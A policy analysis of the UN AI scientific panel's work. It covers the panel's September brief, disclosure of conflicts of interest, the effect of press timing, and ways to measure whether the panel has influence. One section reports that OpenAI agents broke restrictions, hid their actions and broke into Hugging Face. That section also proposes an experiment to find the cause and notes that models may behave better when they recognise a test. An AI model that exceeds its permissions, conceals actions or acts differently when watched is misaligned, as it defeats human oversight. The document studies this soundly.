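| Record of dissent | Partly met | Some experts find these outcomes plausible, while "others dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely" |
| Disclosure of members' interests | Partly met | Members must disclose their interests to the UN, and "serve in their personal capacity" |
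| Outside review | Not shown | The panel released an "advance unedited version" and its press release names no reviewers |
| Record of versions | Met | "Updated versions will be posted at this link, with earlier versions listed below" |

The list of sources shows who produced the evidence. A full label would also show what METR had checked for each finding. This matters most for claims about training, which cannot be checked against Hugging Face's records.

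The passage on extinction improves on the panel's July discussion of loss of control, which left out experts who considered the catastrophic version implausible. However, the passage records disagreement in the field but not among the panel's 40 members. A government would also want to know how many of them accepted the "more insidious" interpretation.

Disclosure caused the most trouble. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", which became news four days after the release. A tie to OpenAI's funders does not show that anyone changed the brief, but the panel had just judged an incident at that company. The panel also includes employees of OpenAI's competitors, and the press release does not list the brief's writers or any recusals.

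Bengio's other positions later attracted attention too. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) described how Britain planned to award a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded, partly because he chaired the International AI Safety Report. Bengio also joined the board of a funding programme that supports a project he leads. Kahl complains that each role may have proper rules, but there is no evidence that anyone checks how the roles fit together. A public declaration attached to the brief could have covered these roles in a paragraph.

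In July, an article in Tech Policy Press raised the question of whether governments could filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. According to the September press release, the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This protects the panel from political editing but makes outside scientific review more important.

### One finding as a graded statement

The panel's most disputed finding is that training can produce agents that have their own goals, "knowingly violate safety instructions" and hide what they do. This combines what agents did, what they supposedly knew and what caused it. A graded version could read:

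> While working on hard tasks, some of OpenAI's agents broke restrictions and tried to hide it (established but incomplete, because the main records are OpenAI's and METR's investigators spent only six days at the company). It is unclear how much of this behaviour came from training and how much from the way OpenAI set up the tests (inconclusive). If training was the main cause, better security at one company would not stop similar agents from trying to break restrictions elsewhere.

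The word "knowingly" is gone because the only evidence for it is text whose meaning experts dispute. The claim that agents broke into Hugging Face could appear separately as well established, since both companies' records support it.

| Position | Best evidence | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training was the main cause | OpenAI's investigation, and research on reward hacking | The same model rarely breaks restrictions when tasks have a permitted solution and OpenAI enforces the rules |
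| The test conditions were the main cause | Agents had a fixed goal, and rules were weak or unenforced | The same model breaks restrictions about as often under better conditions |

An experiment could help decide between them. Suppose an independent assessor ran the research model on a sealed network, 500 times under the summer's conditions and 500 times with solvable tasks and enforced rules. If agents broke restrictions in 40 runs under the summer's conditions and two under the new ones, the test conditions would matter most. If the numbers were 40 and 35, the critics' explanation would look weak, and the assessor could then compare versions of the model with different training.

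The model might recognise the experiment and behave better than usual, so a low count would be less informative than a high one. OpenAI would also have to supply the model. METR's later agreement to study misbehaviour during OpenAI's training could produce related evidence, though on different models.

### Releasing the brief during high-level week

The panel timed its brief to reach senior politicians, and few scientific assessments reach so many of them so soon. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reported that the panel published an unedited version so that world leaders gathering in New York for the General Assembly's high-level week could have it. The panel also offered members for interviews. Two days later, Bengio spoke about the incident at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

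The timing helped the brief get attention more than it helped any scheduled decision. High-level week consists largely of speeches, and the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance was eight months away. If the panel had taken another two weeks for outside review, it would have lost its audience, but governments could still have used the brief to prepare for the dialogue.

The press release showed signs of haste, printing one sentence of a quotation from panel member Qinghua Lu twice. More seriously, news outlets repeated its most dramatic line, that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling", more widely than the panel's caveats. Xinhua put the word in its headline and left out the panel's statement that it did not predict severe loss of control. The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is 'unravelling'* (2026) applied the word to AI safety as a whole. The UN's own news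 service, in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), wrote that "firewalls" were unravelling and presented an assessment without recommendations as a call for action. The panel had encouraged that reading, since the sentence it printed twice begins "We need to adapt existing safeguards".

Bengio's speech also risked blurring the line between his views and the panel's. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, the panel's co-chair told members that they faced an "unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions. On 8 October, he urged safety-minded researchers to leave those companies (*Bengio*, 2026). Scientists are entitled to campaign, and Bengio may be right. But an official who heard the speech could easily mistake its conclusions for the panel's, and a company that disliked the brief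 could dismiss both the speech and the brief as one person's opinion.

The panel could have asked a member with no public position on loss of control to present the brief that week, and Bengio could have begun by explaining which statements were the panel's. The panel could also have put its refusal to predict severe loss of control in the first paragraph of the press release. It can correct the brief later, but most people who saw the September headlines will never open the edited version.

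## Judging whether the body works

The wide press coverage of the UN Panel's September brief does not show whether the brief changed any government's decision. Researchers have tried for decades to establish when environmental assessments change policy, and their results give an AI body good reason to be cautious about claiming success.

### When assessments have influenced policy

The Global Environmental Assessment Project, which produced the case for credibility, salience and legitimacy, set out to explain why only some assessments matter. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) reports that the researchers first defined influence as leading governments and others to adopt policies or behaviour they would not otherwise have adopted. This definition missed too much, because influence is often indirect and can take years to appear,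 so they also looked for changes in who took part in a debate, what those people believed and wanted, and how they described the problem.

A single score for influence would hide how it varies between places, between users and over time. Projections of sea-level rise, for example, had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawaii but contributed to longer-term changes in how both states approached the issue. Global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. In Zimbabwe, some farmers used El Niño rainfall forecasts when deciding what to plant, and others did not.

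The cases also provide conflicting evidence on how much design matters. Poland and Bulgaria responded differently to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank, and Liliana Andonova attributed this to differences in the process, from data collection to the final report. But Stacy VanDeveer found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because of changes in politics rather than in the assessments. An AI body could likewise be ignored despite careful work, and an alarming incident could bring it an eager audience even if its work were mediocre.

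These cases share the limits of the project's earlier studies. The researchers also revised their theory halfway through and then went back to the cases that had suggested the changes, so those cases are not an independent test of it. Clark and colleagues concluded that an assessment may have no influence even if it reaches the threshold on all three attributes.

Global environmental assessments have since become more ambitious. *The future of Global Environmental Assessments* (Bennett, Reid and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 140 of them since 1977. *40 years of global environmental assessments* (Jabbour and Flachsland, 2017) found that the work had become much more complex, but the teams managing it had not grown to match. In the 20 assessments it reviewed, the number of objectives per assessment rose significantly while the number of authors hardly changed. Having more objectives makes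 success harder to achieve and also harder to judge, because an assessment with a dozen objectives will probably meet a few of them, and its organizers can advertise those.

### What would have happened without the report

Bennett and colleagues consider the 1985 ozone assessment, which came two years before the Montreal Protocol and is arguably the strongest example of a link between an assessment and a treaty. But scientists also reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which would have alarmed governments anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the assessment contributed to the treaty.

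Evaluators often fill this gap by asking the people involved. *Global environmental assessments* (Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch, 2017) relied on participants' perceptions to study how an IPCC report and a UN environmental outlook had their effects, and found that assessments work partly by changing who talks to whom. *A road map for global environmental assessments* (Kowarsch, Jabbour and colleagues, 2017) credits IPCC assessments with building support for the Paris Agreement. One of its co-authors, Robert Watson, is a former chair of the IPCC. People like Watson know best how an assessment reached negotiators, but they also have reason to overrate work they spent years on.

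There is no widely accepted way to compare how well assessments perform, according to Alcamo (2017), in *Evaluating the impacts of global environmental assessments*, who proposes borrowing the logic model from programme evaluation. A logic model sets out each step by which an activity should lead to a result. For one of the UN Panel's findings it might run as follows:

1. The panel reports that AI systems work worse in underrepresented languages.
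2. A health ministry reads this before it buys a medical chatbot.
3. The ministry asks suppliers for test results in its patients' languages.
4. It rejects a system that does badly, or pays for improvements.
5. Patients get fewer wrong answers.

An evaluator can check each step by looking for a document, such as a briefing note, a tender or a clinic's error records. If the ministry's tenders already required such tests before the panel published its finding, the finding made no difference at step three. The body should write down its model of these steps before publishing a report, because afterwards anyone can construct a plausible path from the report to a good outcome.

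Experiments can answer a small part of the question. Suppose 60 ministries ask for a briefing on a report, but the body has staff to brief only 30 of them in the first six months, so it chooses which 30 by lot. If 18 of the 30 briefed ministries then change a purchasing rule and 9 of the other 30 do, the difference is 30 percentage points. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 54 points. The experiment would measure the effect of the briefing but not of the report itself, which every ministry can read. It would still be better evidence than asking officials whether they found the briefing useful.

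### Tests for five audiences

Credibility, salience and legitimacy depend on who is judging, so each test needs a named audience. The thresholds in the table are examples, and a body should publish its own before it collects any data.

| Audience | Indicator | Source of data | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Credibility: the evidence supports the grades | Two outside specialists regrade 20 randomly chosen findings without seeing the original grades | Both give a lower grade to more than four findings |
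| Scientists | Legitimacy: critics recognise their own position in the text | Interviews with researchers whose views the report does not adopt | Most think the report misstates their view |
| Governments with leading AI companies | Legitimacy: they keep taking part | Records of attendance, comments and evidence supplied | One of them stays away and supplies nothing for a year |
| Governments without leading AI companies | Salience: answers arrive in time to use | A log of their questions, with interviews six months after each answer | Fewer than half can name a decision in which they used the answer |
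| Companies | Legitimacy: they consider the body fair | Replies to its evidence requests, compared with what the same companies give other assessors | Companies cooperate with other assessors but refuse this body |
| The public | Credibility: people trust the body whatever their politics | The same survey in at least 20 countries every year | Trust is high among supporters of some parties and low among supporters of others |

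The comparison with other assessors matters because a refusal alone is ambiguous. A company that refuses all assessors may be secretive, but one that admits METR and refuses an international body probably objects to something about that body, such as having competitors' employees as members.

The body should not add the results into a total score, because high marks from scientists cannot make up for a government that has stopped listening to the body. The three attributes also overlap, so a total could count the same complaint twice.

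Most of these tests measure opinions, and people may trust a body whose findings are wrong. The body should therefore also check its old findings. For instance, an outside group could examine every finding the body graded "well established" two years earlier and count how many were already wrong when published. If more than one in 20 were, that would suggest the body gives its top grade too easily.

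### How IPBES measures itself

IPBES has gone further than most assessment bodies in inviting outside criticism. An external panel reviewed it at the end of its first work programme, and a second panel, with 12 members, reported in November 2025. The second panel's report, *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025), found that governments were making too little use of the platform's assessments. It would be hard to tell whether some of the report's recommendations had been carried out. For example, one, quoted in IPCC's *Matters related to UNFCCC* (2026), is for IPBES to "enhance the opportunities for collaboration" with its UN partners, which a single extra meeting might satisfy.

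At the February 2026 Plenary in Manchester, governments asked for a "holistic indicator framework" covering both performance and impact by their next session. In the meantime, they approved a set of indicators for the platform's work on training, knowledge and policy support. The table shows four of the indicators listed in Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead |
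|---|---|---|
| New or revised policies that refer to or apply IPBES findings | That officials used a finding, or wanted to be seen using it | The government may have made the decision first and added the citation later |
| Share of surveyed policymakers who find its products usable | Whether the work suits the people who answer | Officials who have never heard of IPBES are unlikely to take part |
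| Projects or money that address gaps IPBES identified | Influence on research | Funders may have planned the projects already |
| Views and downloads of data and other products | How many times people or programs opened them | Opening a file is not using it |

The first indicator comes closest to measuring influence, and IPBES could improve it cheaply. An evaluator could take a random sample of 30 policies that cite a finding and ask the officials who drafted each one when they first read the finding and what the draft contained before that.

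IPBES has left its Bureau and expert panel to design the framework that will help governments judge the work of both. Members and outsiders can submit proposals on the review's recommendations, but an independent evaluator should choose the final measures. Timing is also a problem because, if governments adopt the framework in late 2027, only about three years of the work programme will remain and nobody will have measured a baseline for any new indicator.

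### Press coverage, downloads and vague agreement

In Manchester, the IPBES secretariat presented statistics on the platform's growing media visibility and the success of its podcast. At the same meeting, the Latin American and Caribbean members said that getting countries to use the assessments was one of the platform's "greatest challenges". Publicity had clearly not ensured that countries used the assessments. Coverage can also do harm when headlines drop the caveats, as they did in September.

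Download counts are also a poor measure of whether the body works. Suppose a report gets 200,000 downloads in a month. If automated programs make half of them and government staff make 1% of the rest, only 1,000 come from governments. The count doesn't show whether those staff read past the first page, or whether 900 of their downloads came from the same capital.

Of these signs, unanimity looks the most impressive and is the hardest to interpret. Bennett and colleagues observe that when every country can dispute a summary, the result may be unclear text that plays down urgency and avoids specific actions. Experts can also produce such text without government involvement. All 40 members of a panel could accept that "AI may affect employment", but no minister would learn anything from it. A specific claim about the jobs of Americans aged 22 to 25 is harder to agree on because it could turn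 out to be false.

Before publication, the body could ask two members who usually disagree to write down separately what evidence would prove a sentence wrong. If their answers are incompatible, they have agreed on little more than the wording.

### What governments asked the UN Panel

When the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, developing countries and the European Union wanted different things from them. According to the UN transcript, Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked what "concrete recommendation" the panel was considering to give countries equitable access to AI. The group also asked about finance, technology transfer, intellectual property barriers, and how the panel's work would feed into UN negotiations. The EU asked mostly about method: how the panel handled members' ties to technology companies, how its report would reflect scientific disagreements,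 and how it found evidence on countries where data are scarce.

Yoshua Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it. He read the mandate correctly, but his answer disappointed many of those asking. China wanted recommendations that were "practical, effective and actionable", while India, which also belongs to the G77, warned the panel against "policy prescription". No report could have satisfied both, so the fair test of the panel's legitimacy here is whether it keeps to its mandate and explains itself.

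Bengio said that each member could review the whole report before release and decline to sign off, and that the report would have recorded this at the end. The published disclaimer leaves this procedure out. Nobody declined, which is some evidence of real agreement, but declining to endorse an entire report is a drastic step for someone who objects to two paragraphs. Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methods and how it divided the drafting between members and others. Maria Ressa described the drafting as collective, but neither co-chair told the meeting whether the panel would publish its methods.

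The EU also proposed nine subjects for thematic briefs. Two of them, the environment and children, were on the panel's own list, but an incident at a company determined the subject of the first brief.

### How speakers used the report in Geneva

The Global Dialogue in July was the report's first chance to be useful. Co-chair Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica used figures on the concentration of models and computing power to argue that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", in a session on safe AI recorded in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*. She then proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 dialogue. This is close to what the panel's founders hoped for, since scientists supplied the evidence and a government drew its own conclusion.

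It also illustrates the problem of attribution. Bogantes Zamora cited the panel's assessment when she said that 118 countries have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. A UN advisory body had published that figure in 2024, so she could have made the point without the panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the same session that the panel had stressed the need to keep overseeing AI systems as their behaviour changes. But Gill leads the panel's secretariat, and he added that another UN project had reached the same view.

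A reference in a law, a budget or a regulator's guidance would be stronger evidence than one in a speech, which commits nobody to anything, but the five months to December 2026 is a short time for one to appear. Anyone looking for such references would need to search in many languages and ask officials about uses they did not cite.

### Supporters and critics of the July report

*First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, praises the panel for putting AI's capabilities, benefits, risks and missing evidence into one framework, and for treating developing countries as more than recipients of technology. It also identifies gaps in the panel's report, such as who is liable when an AI agent causes damage, and notes that the donors included three rich governments and a foundation. The centre was pleased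 that the panel recognised the contribution of Chinese open models, so it was not impartial, but its praise is still mild evidence that the report was acceptable in a country with leading AI companies.

The UN panel's definition of AI drew the most detailed objection. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares it with earlier definitions. The 2019 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored the second. The UN panel describes "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio argues that this draws attention away from the people who build AI, and that policies based on the report will overlook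 them too.

The omission is real, and the panel could correct it with a few words. It is less certain that the omission will weaken any policy, because a law can define AI without mentioning people and still place duties on developers in other articles, as the EU's does. Salvaggio also quotes the panel's statement that "design and deployment decisions" are the primary drivers of harm. The dispute does expose a flaw in counting citations, because the count would rise even if a parliament copied the definition into a law that let developers escape responsibility.

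In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) credits the panel with confronting the economic power behind AI more directly than earlier UN documents did. He objects that the panel also promotes the rapid spread of AI, which depends on the few companies that hold this power. A country may build its own data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models.

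McNeil faults the panel for failing to recommend reforms that would redistribute control. That criticism should be directed at the governments that barred the panel from making recommendations. But he also asks whether local investment in AI makes a country less dependent, a question the panel is allowed to answer. The panel has acknowledged that countries relying on foreign systems may lose "practical control" over them. A comparison of countries that tried different policies would be more useful to a finance minister than another warning about concentration.

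### Early results for the UN Panel

| Audience | Result by December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Mixed | No member refused to sign off on the July report, but outside researchers dispute its definition of AI and, like the Umeå group, its disclosure of interests |
| Governments with leading AI companies | Passing for China, heading for failure with the United States | China spoke in support in June; the United States voted against the members' appointment and did not speak at the briefing |
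| Governments without leading AI companies | Promising, but too early to judge | Costa Rica used the evidence to support a proposal, which is not yet a decision |
| Companies | Unknown | The test needs a record of the panel's requests and the companies' replies |
| The public | Unknown | The test needs surveys, and press coverage is no substitute |

The American result is the most serious, and better science may not change it, because the United States objected to the UN having this role at all. The two unknowns are easier to fix. If the panel starts logging its requests to companies and commissions a first public survey before its next report, governments will have a baseline for later results when the General Assembly reviews the panel.
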